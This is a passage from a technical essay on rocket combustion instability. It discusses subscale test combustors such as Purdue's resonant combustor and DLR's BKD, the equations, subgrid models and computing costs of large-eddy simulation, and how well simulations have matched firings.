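Evaporation rate and acoustic frequency do not scale in quite the same proportion. According to a correlation that Hulka cites, halving the diameter of the holes that produce colliding jets makes the drops evaporate 2.7 times faster, while halving the chamber's dimensions only doubles the acoustic frequency. Miniature injectors are also a poor guide to efficiency, so engineers prefer to measure it in a small chamber with full-size elements. One small combustor is therefore unlikely to be enough for studying both stability and efficiency.

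Engineers can also change the shape of a smaller chamber to preserve the full engine's frequencies. Combs and Lawhead (1963), in *Modeling Techniques for Liquid Propellant Rocket Combustion Processes*, concluded that a model for studying acoustic instability must match the full engine's frequency, chamber pressure and propellant flow per unit of injector area. Anderson, Sisco and colleagues (2003), in *Subscale Test Methods for Combustion Devices*, list several approaches, including wedge-shaped slices and flat chambers like those of the F-1 programme.

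Another option is a round chamber whose first tangential mode has the same frequency as the full engine's third. Within a round chamber, the third tangential mode's frequency is 2.28 times the first's, so if both chambers contain the same gas, the smaller one must be 44% as wide as the engine. This exposes full-size injector elements to a realistic frequency, but not to that of the engine's first tangential mode.

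### One injector at atmospheric pressure

*Experimental Methodology for Measuring Combustion and Injection-Coupled Responses*, by Cavitt, Frederick and Bazarov, describes a method Soviet engineers used while developing the RD-170. They tested a single full-size injector and matched the full engine's oscillation frequency, but kept the chamber close to atmospheric pressure, where long firings do no damage.

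The RD-170's chambers are 380 millimetres wide. Sound travels a little more slowly in the model's gas, so Cavitt and colleagues calculated that their model chamber should be 350 millimetres wide to have the same first tangential mode frequency, about 2,040 hertz. The injector sits near the wall to excite that mode. Engineers hold the fuel flow steady, vary the oxidizer flow and note where oscillations begin. Repeating this at other fuel flows maps the unstable region and shows how far the engine's normal operating point lies from it.

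The model burns gases, although the engine's fuel is liquid kerosene. This substitution is justified on the grounds that a fluid above its critical pressure and temperature has no surface tension and behaves like a dense gas, so the model has to reproduce mixing but not the formation of drops. The RD-170's kerosene does not fully meet this condition, because it enters the injector 183 kelvin below its critical temperature. The method therefore has to assume that the surrounding hot oxygen heats it almost at once. The model also has only one injector, so it leaves out the neighbouring sprays, which can affect stability.

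Some evidence suggests that such maps are realistic. *A Experimental Study on Combustion-Stability Rating in a Subscale Chamber* describes a related method that uses air injection. The method produced two regions of instability, which matched those from hot-fire tests at full-scale flow rates reasonably well. It is meant for injectors in which the mixing of fuel and oxidizer jets is the main trigger of instability.

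### A combustor built to be unstable

Engineers at Purdue University simplified the problem further by studying one injector and waves that run along the chamber. In *Integrated Method for Combustion Stability Prediction*, Yu, O'Hara and colleagues (2011) modelled their injector on those of engines like the RD-170, in which hot, oxygen-rich gas flows through a tube and meets the fuel near its end. In the Purdue combustor, hydrogen peroxide broke down over a catalyst into oxygen and steam at about 1,030 kelvin, hot enough to ignite kerosene without a spark. The chamber was 38 centimetres long and ran at about 28 atmospheres, with 6.2 kilograms of oxidizer for every kilogram of fuel.

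The engineers matched the oxidizer tube's resonance to the chamber's so that oscillations would start by themselves. They tried tubes either a quarter or half of a sound wavelength long, each with a choked and an unchoked inlet. The gas in a choked inlet reaches the speed of sound, so pressure waves in the tube cannot travel back into the supply, as they can when the gas is slower.

All four combinations became unstable. The quarter-wave tube with a choked inlet was the most stable, and the half-wave tube with a choked inlet was the least stable. In one typical case, the waves had steep fronts and the oscillation reached about 36% of the mean chamber pressure.

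In full-scale rocket tests, the half-wave tube had also been the least stable, but with the slower inlet. The small combustor therefore reproduced the effect of the tube's length but not that of the inlet. When the engineers replaced liquid kerosene with methane gas, the choked half-wave tube went from the least stable arrangement to the most stable.

The combustor could also become unstable when the tube and chamber did not match exactly. Sisco, in *Measurement and analysis of an unstable model rocket combustor*, calculated that the tube matched the second longitudinal mode of a 50.8-centimetre chamber. However, the combustor became unstable in the first mode.

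### What repeats from one firing to the next

In a later version, the continuously variable resonance combustor, a moving inlet shortened the tube from 19 to 9.5 centimetres during a firing with methane. The oscillation was strongest at intermediate lengths. It started and stopped at the same lengths whether the tube was getting longer or shorter. The M-1's screech had not been reversible in this way. The Purdue combustor is therefore well suited to studying spontaneous instability but probably poorly suited to studying triggered instability.

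The engineers also fired the combustor with the tube fixed at five lengths, and Yu and colleagues report two firings at each of three of those lengths.

| Tube length | Growth rate (per second) | Limit-cycle amplitude (kilopascals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.1 cm | none obtained | 14 |
| 16.5 cm | 165 and 148 | 241 and 228 |
| 14.0 cm | 270 and 247 | 221 and 214 |
| 10.2 cm | 318 and 179 | 131 and 145 |
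| 9.5 cm | 37 | 28 |

The amplitudes in each pair of firings differ by about a tenth at most. The growth rates agree about as well at two of the lengths, but at 10.2 centimetres one rate is 1.8 times the other. In the earlier kerosene tests, the amplitudes repeated fairly well but the growth rates did not.

Analysts have very little data from which to measure a growth rate. At a rate of 247 per second, an oscillation grows tenfold in 9 milliseconds, or about 12 cycles. Before that, the pressure had grown and decayed irregularly for more than 200 cycles, so the analyst must also decide where the real growth begins. The limit cycle lasts much longer, and an analyst can average about 2,000 cycles of it in 1.5 seconds.

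This variation in growth rate between firings limits how well the measurements can test a model. Two models that predicted growth rates of 180 and 320 per second for the 10.2-centimetre tube would each agree with one of the firings. Amplitude is a more reliable check, but it depends on different physics, including the losses that stop the growth. The oscillation grew faster at 14.0 centimetres than at 16.5 in every firing, but ended up smaller.

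Sisco estimated growth rates indirectly by adjusting a four-mode model until its output resembled the measured pressure. These estimates depend partly on that model, so they are weaker evidence than direct measurements for testing another model.

Even the pressure records can be misread, because filtering can make a single steep wave look like several separate oscillations. Hester (2014), in *Distinguishing Harmonic Behavior Of Longitudinal Resonant Combustion*, tested this with artificial signals and concluded that some of the higher harmonics in the Purdue data were real and others came from the processing. Huang, in *Advanced methods for validating combustion instability predictions using pressure measurements*, adds that averaging hides differences between successive cycles.

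### Forty-two injectors and a sideways wave

Unlike the Purdue combustor, BKD produces tangential oscillations. In each of its 42 injectors, hydrogen flows around a tube of liquid oxygen. *Wall heat loads in a cryogenic rocket thrust chamber during thermoacoustic instabilities* (Govaert, Armbruster and colleagues, 2021) gives its thrust as 24 kilonewtons and its heat output as almost 90 megawatts, comparable to a small upper-stage engine.

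BKD is useful for testing simulations because the same hardware can run stably or unstably. *Exploration of combustion instability triggering using Large Eddy Simulation* (Urbano, Selle and colleagues, 2016) covers one stable and one unstable operating point, the first two in the table. *Large-Eddy Simulations of a sub-scale liquid rocket combustor* (Schmitt, Staffelbach and colleagues) covers the other two, which differ only in hydrogen temperature.

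| Oxygen-to-hydrogen ratio (by mass) | Hydrogen temperature | Chamber pressure | First tangential mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 94 K | 69 atm | stable |
| 6 | 96 K | 79 atm | unstable |
| 6 | 58 K | about 79 atm | stable |
| 6 | 132 K | about 79 atm | unstable |

Warmer hydrogen made the combustor unstable in the second pair, whereas colder hydrogen destabilized the M-1 and Hannum and colleagues' engine. An engineer who relied on BKD alone could therefore have changed the M-1's hydrogen temperature in the wrong direction.

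This is probably because BKD's instability works differently. Armbruster, Hardi and Oschwald (2021), in *Experimental Investigation of Injection-Coupled High-Frequency Combustion Instabilities*, trace it to the oxygen tubes, which are 68 millimetres long and resonate near 10,000 hertz. The hydrogen's temperature and the mixture ratio shift the chamber's own frequency. When the first tangential mode matches the tubes' resonance, oxygen enters in pulses in time with the wave, and the heat release pulses too.

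Eight pressure sensors in a ring near the injector recorded the waves at 100,000 readings per second. Optical fibres picked up light from individual flames, which fluctuated mainly at the resonant frequencies of the oxygen tubes. Engineers then installed an 18-millimetre sapphire window and filmed the flame at 60,000 frames per second, about six frames per cycle. The films showed bulges moving down the oxygen jet, at first evenly on both sides. Pulsing flow from the tube should produce this pattern, whereas a sideways wave in the chamber would have made the jet bend from side to side.

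At the operating point that the engineers filmed, the oxygen tube and chamber resonated at 10.2 and 10.4 kilohertz, and the pressure oscillation in the chamber stayed below 1% of the mean pressure. The films therefore show how a flame responds to its oxygen tube, but not a full instability. The flame's light is also not a direct measure of the heat release in Rayleigh's criterion. Researchers in Munich found no general correlation between light and heat release in turbulent flames, though the two may be roughly proportional if the pressure and the stretching of the flame change slowly.

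The engineers found better support for the explanation when they used it to design a remedy. They connected small resonators to the oxygen tubes and tuned them to the tubes' frequencies. At an operating point that had been unstable, the peak near 10,000 hertz fell sharply, with no loss of performance or extra pressure drop. It is less clear how the tubes begin to resonate. *Injection-coupling instabilities in the BKD combustor* examines injectors separately from the chamber to find out whether the flow can make them oscillate without the flame.

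BKD also has a more violent instability. Govaert and colleagues report peak-to-trough pressure swings of more than 80% of the chamber pressure. These occurred in six test runs and usually ended after about a tenth of a second, too soon for the cooling water to show their full effect on the walls. In the one run suitable for analysis, heat flow into the cylindrical wall rose by up to 40%. In a model based on shorter flames, it rose up to sevenfold close to the injector, which would explain why unstable engines usually burn there first.

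The idea of shorter flames came partly from BKH, a rectangular DLR combustor. In *Parametric Study of Injection Conditions with Co-axial Injection*, Webster, Hardi and Oschwald used it to study how flames respond to sound. A siren makes the gas oscillate across a cluster of five flames, which cameras film through large windows. The sideways motion improved mixing and shortened the flames. Hotter gas then filled the region near the injector, and the acoustic frequency rose. BKD's frequency also rose during its violent oscillations, from about 9,500 hertz to almost 12,000.

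Experimenters can use a siren to disturb the flames at chosen times and measure the response directly. But the siren supplies the energy, so the experiment does not show whether the flames could have kept the wave going by themselves.

### Methane

DLR's engineers also ran BKD on liquid oxygen and natural gas that was more than 99.5% methane. The simple formula for the first tangential mode gave 8,742 hertz, but Martin, Armbruster and colleagues measured 4,700 (*Experimental Investigation of Self-Excited Combustion Instabilities in a LOX/LNG Rocket Combustor*). Allowing for cold gas near the injector lowered the estimate to 5,164. To explain the remaining difference, they assumed that the flame had detached and was burning 3 centimetres downstream, which gave 4,740. Thermometers near the injector read about 200 kelvin lower than in other firings, which supports this assumption, but the combustor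 had no window through which to see the flame.

Two kinds of instability appeared, each in two firings. One was tangential and resembled the coupling with the oxygen tubes that engineers had found with hydrogen. The other ran along the chamber, with swings of at least 40% of the mean pressure. It followed a long series of pressure spikes, perhaps caused by the detached flame jumping back towards the injector. These spikes disturbed the combustor much as the explosive charges in a bomb test do. Each died out within a few cycles until one, about 26 seconds into the firing, started a sustained oscillation.

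Both instabilities occurred when the oxygen tubes ended 2 millimetres behind the injector face, and the combustor stayed stable when the tubes were flush with it. Recessed tubes had improved stability in the hydrogen-burning J-2, but a designer who moves from hydrogen to methane cannot assume that they will help.

More recent experiments have moved to lower pressures. In *Simulations of longitudinal combustion instabilities in a LOX-CH4 Liquid Rocket Engine*, Pelenghi, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) check simulations against stable and unstable firings of BKN, a DLR combustor with a single methane-oxygen injector. BKN runs below the critical pressure, as reusable engines often do when they throttle down deeply. Surface tension and drops matter again at these pressures, so results from firings at higher pressure may not apply.

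### From a small combustor to an engine

Explanations of how an instability works have transferred to larger engines better than stability limits have. For example, Armbruster and colleagues note that coupling with the injectors occurs in full-scale main-stage engines as well as in small combustors. But if a designer put BKD's injectors into a chamber five times as wide, the oxygen tubes would still resonate near 5,000 and 10,000 hertz, while the chamber's first tangential mode would drop to about 2,000. The tubes could then couple only with higher modes. The designer could calculate which ones, but would find it harder to predict whether the flames would add enough energy to make them grow.

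Cavitt and colleagues expect small-scale tests to reduce the risk of instability in the full-size engine, but never to replace firing it. Their main advantage is lower cost. Small hardware is cheaper to make, and Hulka adds that testing it takes less propellant and fewer people. BKD burned 6.7 kilograms of propellant per second at the first unstable operating point in the table, while the F-1 burned about 2.6 tonnes per second, nearly 400 times as much. Following Crocco's scaling rule would lose some of the saving, because it requires a test stand that can supply much higher pressures.

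At such low cost, engineers can test many injectors and discard the worst before building anything large. A 2024 patent application, *Rocket Injector Subscale Stability Assessment with Telescoping Piston*, proposes to speed this up with a piston that moves along the chamber during a firing, exposing the injectors to a range of acoustic frequencies. But moving the piston mainly changes the lengthwise modes, and engineers would still have to relate those to sideways waves in a large chamber, which the M-1's engineers had not known how to do.

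## How a large-eddy simulation of a rocket engine works and what it costs

Engineers can simulate a chamber at full width and full pressure with all its injectors, a combination that no small combustor allows. They can also calculate the combustion response from the motion of the gas instead of inferring it from a firing. The usual method is large-eddy simulation (LES), which calculates the large turbulent motions and approximates the small ones with models.

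### The equations

Divide the chamber into small cells. In each cell, mass, momentum, energy and the amount of each chemical species change only because of what crosses the cell's sides, the forces on it and the reactions inside it:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0 (mass)

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρuu) = −∇p + ∇·σ (momentum)

∂(ρE)/∂t + ∇·[(ρE + p)u] = ∇·(σ·u − q) (energy)

∂(ρYₖ)/∂t + ∇·(ρuYₖ) = −∇·Jₖ + ωₖ (each species k)

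Here ρ is density, u velocity, p pressure and σ the viscous stress. E is the energy per kilogram, including chemical energy, and q is the flow of heat by conduction and diffusion. Yₖ is species k's share of the mass, Jₖ its diffusive flux and ωₖ the rate at which reactions produce it. The equation of state gives the pressure from the density, temperature and composition.

Sound waves, flames and Rayleigh's feedback loop all follow from these equations, so modelers don't have to add an instability by hand. With an exact solution and exact inputs, an oscillation would grow or die out in the simulation as it does in the engine.

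### Why nobody resolves everything

Turbulent eddies break up into smaller eddies until viscosity stops them. The ratio of the largest eddies' width to the smallest's is roughly the Reynolds number to the power ¾. A reasonable guess for the F-1's Reynolds number, based on the engine's size, pressure and gas speed, is ten million. In a chamber one metre wide, the smallest eddies would then be about 6 micrometres across, and flames at the engine's pressure can be about as thin.

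A direct numerical simulation resolves all of this. Dividing a cubic metre into cells one micrometre wide gives 10¹⁸ of them, and storing a single number for each would take eight million terabytes. In the simplest kind of solver, a time step cannot be longer than sound takes to cross a cell, which here is less than a nanosecond. Simulating 45 milliseconds, the recovery time allowed for the flight-qualified F-1, would take more than 50 million steps.

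Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* that simulating the flame behind even a single injector typically takes a trillion cells and millions of steps. Laurent used direct simulation only for a two-dimensional region at the lip of one injector, where the flame attaches, and used LES for the rest of that flame.

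Reynolds-averaged methods take relatively little computation because they model the effect of every eddy and compute only an average flow. They often do badly when the flow separates from a surface or recirculates. *Combustion Dynamics of Ten-injector Rocket Engine Using Flamelet Progress Variable* (Zhan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used a hybrid method called detached-eddy simulation, which averages the turbulence near walls and resolves large eddies elsewhere. LES takes more computation than either, but it resolves the large eddies that carry fuel and oxidizer past each other and largely determine when heat is released.

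### Filtering

An LES starts by smoothing every quantity over a small region, usually about the size of a cell. Because density varies so much in a rocket chamber, analysts weight the smoothing by mass. With an overbar for the plain average, the filtered velocity is

ũ = (average of ρu)/ρ̄

Filtering the momentum equation gives back the same equation for ũ plus one extra stress:

ρ̄ [(uu)~ − ũũ]

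The first term in the brackets is the filtered product of the velocities, and the second is the product of the filtered velocities. If half the gas in a cell moves left at 10 metres per second and half moves right at the same speed, the filtered velocity is zero, but the average of the squared velocity is 100 m²/s². The small eddies carry momentum that cannot be calculated from ũ alone, so the equations are "unclosed" and a subgrid model has to supply the missing term.

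A simulation can use small cells where the flow matters most and larger ones elsewhere. In their 2016 simulation of BKD, the 42-injector German combustor, Urbano and colleagues used small cells around the injectors and coarser ones beyond the first quarter of the chamber. They later mapped Rayleigh's integral and found that about 80% of the driving came from the first 4 centimetres. This supports their choice of cell sizes, though the figure comes from the same simulation.

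### Eddies and flames smaller than a cell

Most subgrid models treat small eddies as extra viscosity. In the oldest and simplest,

μₜ = ρ̄ (CΔ)² |S|

where μₜ is the added viscosity, Δ the cell size, |S| the rate at which the resolved flow is being sheared, and C a constant of between 0.1 and 0.2. Urbano and colleagues used a later variant designed to fade out correctly near walls. The assumption in both is that small eddies, on balance, only drain energy from large ones.

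Small eddies also spread heat and chemicals. Modelers usually divide μₜ by a fixed number to get the spreading rate. For chemical species, Urbano and colleagues used 0.6 and Zhan and colleagues used 0.7. A wrong value makes the propellants mix too early or too late, which moves the heat release and changes its delay.

Doubling the cell size in the formula above quadruples the added viscosity if the shear stays the same. The numerical method also adds some damping, which increases with cell size too. Urbano and colleagues suspected that damping from their coarse mesh might have outweighed the flame's driving of oscillations, because none began in their simulation until they disturbed it.

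Combustion is harder to model than turbulence at scales smaller than the grid. A grid cell might contain hydrogen in one half and oxygen in the other, separated by a thin flame. Its average composition is the same as that of a perfectly mixed gas, which would burn throughout the cell, but the real gas burns only along the boundary. Calculating reaction rates directly from filtered values therefore usually makes the simulated gas burn too fast.

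For BKD, Urbano and colleagues computed two numbers in each cell: the average mixture fraction Z, which is the share of the material that came from the fuel stream, and its variance. They assumed that values of Z within the cell follow a beta distribution, a family of curves fixed by those two numbers. Any other quantity ψ, such as the share of water vapour, then has the average

ψ̃ = ∫ ψ(Z) P(Z) dZ

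where P is the assumed distribution and ψ(Z) comes from a table prepared in advance.

They used a table with only four species and assumed that reactions finish instantly. Hydrogen reacts so fast that this assumption is a fair approximation, but it also fixes the flame to the injector lip. A simulation with instant chemistry could not have produced the detached flame that DLR inferred from BKD's methane firings, however fine its mesh.

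Zhan and colleagues added a third number, a progress variable that measures how far the reaction has gone. Their table, built from a 12-species mechanism, therefore included flames that are going out or reigniting. They simulated a ten-injector methane engine with this model and again with one-step chemistry and no subgrid flame model. The dominant mode was a mixed lengthwise and tangential mode at 3,200 hertz in the first simulation and a pure first tangential mode at 2,600 hertz in the second. A designer using these results to size acoustic cavities would have chosen different sizes depending on the combustion model.

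Reaction speed had a similar effect in an 82-injector simulation that Zhan and colleagues review. At the standard rate, only a lengthwise instability appeared. With slower reactions, less propellant burned close to the injector, the lengthwise oscillation weakened, and the first tangential mode appeared. This result was closer to the experiment.

Tables also have a subtler problem. Zhan and colleagues prepared theirs at one background pressure and used a power law to rescale the reaction rate when the pressure changed. This saves a lot of work, but instability depends on how heat release responds to pressure, and part of that response now comes from an assumed formula.

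### Dense fluids and drops

BKD's oxygen enters the chamber at 111 kelvin, well below its critical temperature of 155 kelvin, while the chamber pressure is well above oxygen's critical pressure of about 50 atmospheres. At these conditions the ideal gas law gives a density of about 280 kilograms per cubic metre, but the real density is around 1,000. A simulation that used the ideal gas law would therefore need a jet more than three times as fast as the real one to deliver the same mass flow.

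Urbano and colleagues used the Soave–Redlich–Kwong equation instead,

p = RT/(v − b) − a(T)/[v(v + b)]

where v is the volume of one mole, R the gas constant and T the temperature. The constant b allows for the space that molecules take up, and a(T) for their attraction to each other. Mixtures need averaged values of a and b, and viscosity and conductivity need their own approximate formulas.

This equation of state can cause numerical errors where dense oxygen meets hot gas. A cell there may contain some of each at the same pressure. A solver that strictly conserves mass and energy adds up those quantities for the two fluids and calculates the cell's pressure from the totals. Because the equation of state is strongly curved there, the result differs from the fluids' original pressure, and the error spreads as a false sound wave. *Numerical analysis on mixing processes for transcritical real-fluid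 simulations* (2017) gives this as the reason researchers developed schemes that conserve energy only approximately.

One of these is the double-flux method, which uses an effective ratio of specific heats to keep the pressure smooth. *Numerical methods to prevent pressure oscillations in transcritical flows* (2017) found its conservation errors acceptable and reported that they vanish quickly for smooth flows. But the boundary of a liquid oxygen jet is far from smooth, and a tiny share of the flame's heat can sustain an instability. An energy error confined to the flame zone is therefore more of a concern when predicting instability than when calculating thrust. The problem is still open. *An Oscillation-Free Real Fluid Quasi-Conservative Finite Volume Method* (2026) calls flows with shocks, phase changes and fluids near their critical points challenging and proposes another scheme.

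JAXA, Japan's space agency, had to abandon its first simulation of a full-size LE-X, a hydrogen-oxygen engine design, when the calculation became numerically unstable. According to *Large-eddy simulation of a full-scale liquid rocket engine combustor*, the greatest difficulty was the boundary between liquid oxygen and burnt gas, where the density changes several hundredfold. For the second attempt, JAXA's engineers wrote a new limiter, a routine that corrects physically impossible values, but they had to strengthen it during the run, which blurred the simulated flames.

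Below the critical pressure, the liquid forms drops with surface tension, so the solver needs more equations. One common approach follows representative drops through the gas and calculates each drop's drag, heating and evaporation. The analyst has to supply the drops' initial sizes or a model of how the jet breaks up, and an error in either shifts the time lag. Another approach treats the liquid and gas as a mixture with a blurred boundary between them.

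JAXA's rocket solver originally handled only a single phase, so it could not simulate throttled reusable engines or many upper-stage engines. JAXA's engineers are now adding the blurred-boundary method, according to the agency's report *Combustion analysis technology* for the year to January 2026. Their three-dimensional test used a jet of liquid nitrogen and nitrogen gas, with no flame.

### Walls, manifolds and the nozzle

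The important eddies near a wall are very small. In *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, Yang and Griffin (2020) calculated how the computation needed to simulate the layer of slow air over a flat plate grows with the Reynolds number. If the LES resolves the eddies at the wall, the computation grows as the Reynolds number to the power 2.72, so a Reynolds number ten times higher takes about 500 times as much computation. If a wall model replaces those eddies, the exponent is only 1.14, and the same increase takes about 14 times as much.

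Urbano and colleagues avoided this computation by letting gas slide freely along the chamber walls, and they let no heat through any wall. The first assumption removes wall friction, one of the ways a wave loses energy. The second leaves the gas at the wall too hot, which changes the local speed of sound. The effect on stability can be large. In a single-injector simulation that Zhan and colleagues cite, holding the wall at a fixed temperature suppressed a spontaneous instability, though a large enough disturbance could still trigger one.

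Wall models also improve predictions of wall heating. When JAXA simulated a small single-injector combustor in Munich, the LES without a wall model predicted too little heat flow into the wall, while the LES with one agreed well with the measurements. In another test combustor, the same solver's acoustic modes agreed well with other simulations but its heat flow was far too low, so an acceptable frequency is little evidence that the rest of the calculation is accurate.

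An LES also requires a choice about how much of the hardware upstream of the injectors to include. Urbano and colleagues included the domes that feed BKD's injectors and fixed the flow and temperature of the propellants entering the domes. Fixing the inflow leaves out any response of the pumps and pipes to pressure waves. Upstream hardware can strongly affect the pressure swings. *Large eddy simulation to investigate open/close-end swirl coaxial injector dynamics* (2025) simulated a methane engine with its manifold included. The swings reached about 200 atmospheres with an injector open at its upstream end, which let the chamber and manifold drive each other, and about 30 atmospheres with a closed one.

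A coarse mesh can also distort the pressure drop across the injectors. BKD's hydrogen flows through a ring-shaped gap 0.25 millimetres wide, and the 2016 mesh had only five cells across the gap at its narrowest. The simulated pressure drop was about 0.9 of the chamber pressure, compared with about 0.3 in the real engine, which would make the hydrogen flow much less sensitive to the oscillation. Urbano and colleagues used a separate acoustic calculation to check that this did not affect the first tangential mode. That calculation left out the flame's response, so it could confirm the mode's frequency and shape but not its growth rate.

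The nozzle is the easiest boundary to model because the flow is choked at the throat, so the solver needs no information from downstream. The nozzle's simulated shape then determines the sound it reflects back into the chamber. The mesh must also include any baffles and absorbers. When JAXA simulated the LE-X combustor without its resonators, the pressure waves grew larger than any that could occur in reality.

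### What a millisecond costs

A processor-hour is one processor core running for one hour. The LE-X figure in the table is calculated from the number of cores and the length of the run.

| Simulation | Injectors | Mesh | Time simulated | Computing per millisecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BKD, 2016 | 42 | 70 million cells | several ms per case | 100,000 processor-hours |
| BKD, high-fidelity estimate | 42 | over 500 million cells | not run | 1,000,000 processor-hours |
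| LE-X | over 500 | 2.6 billion points | 3.8 ms | about 4 million processor-hours |
| JAXA's GPU test | 1 | 20 million points | 0.75 ms | about 190 GPU-hours |

A mesh with seven times as many cells took about ten times as much computing time, because smaller cells also need shorter time steps. Urbano and colleagues chose the coarse mesh so that they had enough computing time to simulate two operating points and several disturbances. The simulated flow started from still gas and took about 8 milliseconds to settle, so an operating point used roughly 800,000 processor-hours before they could disturb it.

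Simulating a bomb test and following the pressure for 45 milliseconds, the F-1's limit, would take 45 million processor-hours at the higher rate for a chamber 8 centimetres wide. BKD oscillates about twenty times faster than the F-1, so 45 milliseconds is a harsh standard for it. Under the usual American formula for damp time, the limit for a 10,000-hertz oscillation would be 12.5 milliseconds, which would still take 12.5 million processor-hours to simulate.

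A chamber one metre wide has an injector face with (100/8)² ≈ 156 times the area of BKD's. With the same cell size, time step and chamber length, the mesh would grow from 500 million cells to 78 billion, and one 45-millisecond run would take about 7 billion processor-hours, or almost ten months on a million cores. The real F-1 had much larger injection holes than BKD, so larger cells might be enough, but it was also longer and burned kerosene, which adds droplets and more complicated chemistry. This rough estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

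Gatza and Huang (2026) give a similar figure in *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations*. They estimate that a fine-mesh LES would take more than a billion processor-hours for an engine with dozens of injectors and more than 10 billion for a full-scale engine with hundreds.

The LE-X run suggests that a cruder simulation can take much less computing time. JAXA used 960 computing nodes for two weeks to simulate 3.8 milliseconds. At that rate, 45 milliseconds would take about 180 million processor-hours, or more than five months on the same nodes. The run took less computing time partly because it used a coarser mesh around each injector and looked up fluid properties in tables. However, the flow had not settled, and the run did not reproduce stable combustion. JAXA later simulated a smaller combustor with 42 injectors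 as a "stepping stone" to the full-scale one (JAXA, 2024).

Long simulations are already possible for small groups of injectors. Bhattacharya, Sharma and De (2025), in *Data-driven stability analysis in a multi-element supercritical Liquid Oxygen-methane combustor*, used 60-millisecond pressure records from an LES of a seven-injector combustor. They still considered that mapping the stable and unstable conditions by LES alone would take a prohibitive amount of computation, because each condition needs its own run.

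Analysts can reduce the computation needed by using coarser meshes, simpler chemistry or two dimensions instead of three. Gatza and Huang warn that the results may then have limited relevance to the real engine. Two-dimensional simulations, for example, leave out spinning waves, as the F-1 programme's flat chambers did.

### Graphics processors and exascale machines

Graphics processors (GPUs) have changed how much hardware and energy these simulations need. *Can Explicit Subgrid Models Enhance Implicit LES Simulations?* (2025) found that one GPU on a Spanish supercomputer did the work of about 280 processor cores and used less than half the energy. The gain was smaller for JAXA's combustion solver, where one GPU of an older type matched 2.6 of JAXA's 48-core processors, or about 125 cores.

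If a rocket code gained the full factor of 280, the 45-million-hour BKD run would take a thousand GPUs about a week, and the 7-billion-hour run for the one-metre chamber would take 10,000 GPUs three and a half months. Gatza and Huang wrote in April 2026 that high-fidelity simulations of large engines "remain far out of reach". That seems right for a design campaign with hundreds of runs, but the largest machines may now be able to complete a single run.

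The largest combustion simulations so far have been demonstrations of computing speed. Guo and colleagues ran their program DeepFlame on up to 618 billion cells for a standard test flow in a box, using neural networks to replace the slow calculations of chemistry and fluid properties. They also simulated a complete methane engine with 127 injectors and about 21 billion cells, but for only 100 time steps. At the 10-nanosecond step of their benchmark, that covers one microsecond, or 1/2,000 of one F-1 oscillation. The engine run showed that a mesh of this size fits on the machine, but it was too short to show whether the engine is stable.

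Simulations of exhaust plumes use even larger meshes. Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used more than 100 trillion grid points in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*. The aim is to learn how the plumes of dozens of engines drive hot gas back towards the rocket's base, according to LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan*. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University simulated 33 plumes with 6.8 trillion cells on tens of thousands of Chinese-made GPUs, according to 量子位's *火箭回收的“命门”，被国产算力拿下了* (2026). These simulations cover the flow outside the engines and leave out the injection and burning that drive combustion instability.

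A larger computer also helps more with simulating more cells than with simulating a longer period. In the Chinese plume simulation, quadrupling the number of GPUs allowed four times as many cells with only about 1% more time per step. On a mesh of fixed size, the same increase made the calculation 2.9 times faster. When Guo and colleagues used 32 times as many nodes on a fixed mesh, their fastest version ran only 13 times faster. Each time step depends on the one before it, so the steps can't be computed in parallel. At the 6-nanosecond step of the LE-X simulation, simulating 45 milliseconds takes 7.5 million consecutive steps.

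### Errors that more computing does not remove

More computing power would have allowed more cells in BKD's hydrogen gap and probably improved the mixing farther downstream, where some oxygen left the simulated chamber unburned and the pressure and temperature came out about 5% low. JAXA found that simulating a two-dimensional hydrogen-oxygen flame required at least 30 grid points across the tip of the wall between the two propellants. In BKD that tip is 0.2 millimetres thick, so the same rule would require a grid spacing of about 7 micrometres there.

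Engineers can look for errors of this kind by refining the mesh and checking whether the answer changes. The result is harder to interpret for LES than for most calculations, because refining the mesh usually also narrows the filter and weakens the effect of the subgrid model. If the oscillation disappears, the analyst cannot immediately tell which of these changes was responsible.

A finer grid makes the turbulence model matter less because fewer eddies are left to model, but it does not correct an assumption of instant chemistry, fix a wrong rule for how jets break into drops, or supply missing reaction rates. The chemical model behind Zhan and colleagues' table had been tested between 10 and 100 atmospheres, but they used it at about 200. SpaceX's Raptor runs at about 300 atmospheres.

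Guo and colleagues found that temperatures from DeepFlame, which uses neural networks, differed from those of a conventional solver by 0.3% on average and 1.5% at most. This comparison checks how closely the networks reproduce the solver's calculations. Both methods rely on the same reaction rates, so if those rates were wrong at high pressure, both results would be wrong.

The simulation also needs inputs that nobody knows exactly: the size of each injector hole, the propellant temperature at each injector, the response of the feed lines, and the disturbances the engine will meet. Each run gives only one recovery time, so an analyst would have to repeat it with many slightly different inputs to get a spread of recovery times like the one in the F-1's bomb tests.

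Researchers at Stanford are using this approach to study a different question, whether a laser will reliably ignite a methane-oxygen rocket combustor in flight. *Modeling strategies and experimental comparison for large-eddy simulations* describes experiments and sets of simulations at several levels of detail, with the simulations run on machines that have both ordinary processors and GPUs. The runs are independent, so adding computers lets more simulations run at once. But researchers still need measurements from real hardware to decide how widely to vary each input.

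## How well simulations have matched real combustors

In 2017, Schmitt and colleagues simulated BKD, the German combustor with 42 injectors, at two operating points. The simulation remained stable at the point where the real combustor was unstable. At the other point, where the real combustor was stable, the simulation developed an oscillation by itself, with about the same frequency, pattern and size as the instability engineers had measured in the real combustor.

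A simulation can get the frequency and amplitude of an instability right and still be wrong about whether it will occur. Frequency is the easiest of the three to predict, because it depends mostly on the chamber's dimensions and the speed of sound. Amplitude also depends on how the flame responds to large waves and on what stops their growth. Whether the instability occurs, which designers most need to know, depends on a small difference between the energy the flame supplies to the wave and the energy the wave loses.

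As far as the published accounts show, in every comparison with measurements described below, engineers had fired the combustor before analysts simulated it. The analysts could therefore have chosen an operating point, a mesh or a chemical model with the test results in mind, even if they never adjusted anything to fit them.

### One injector

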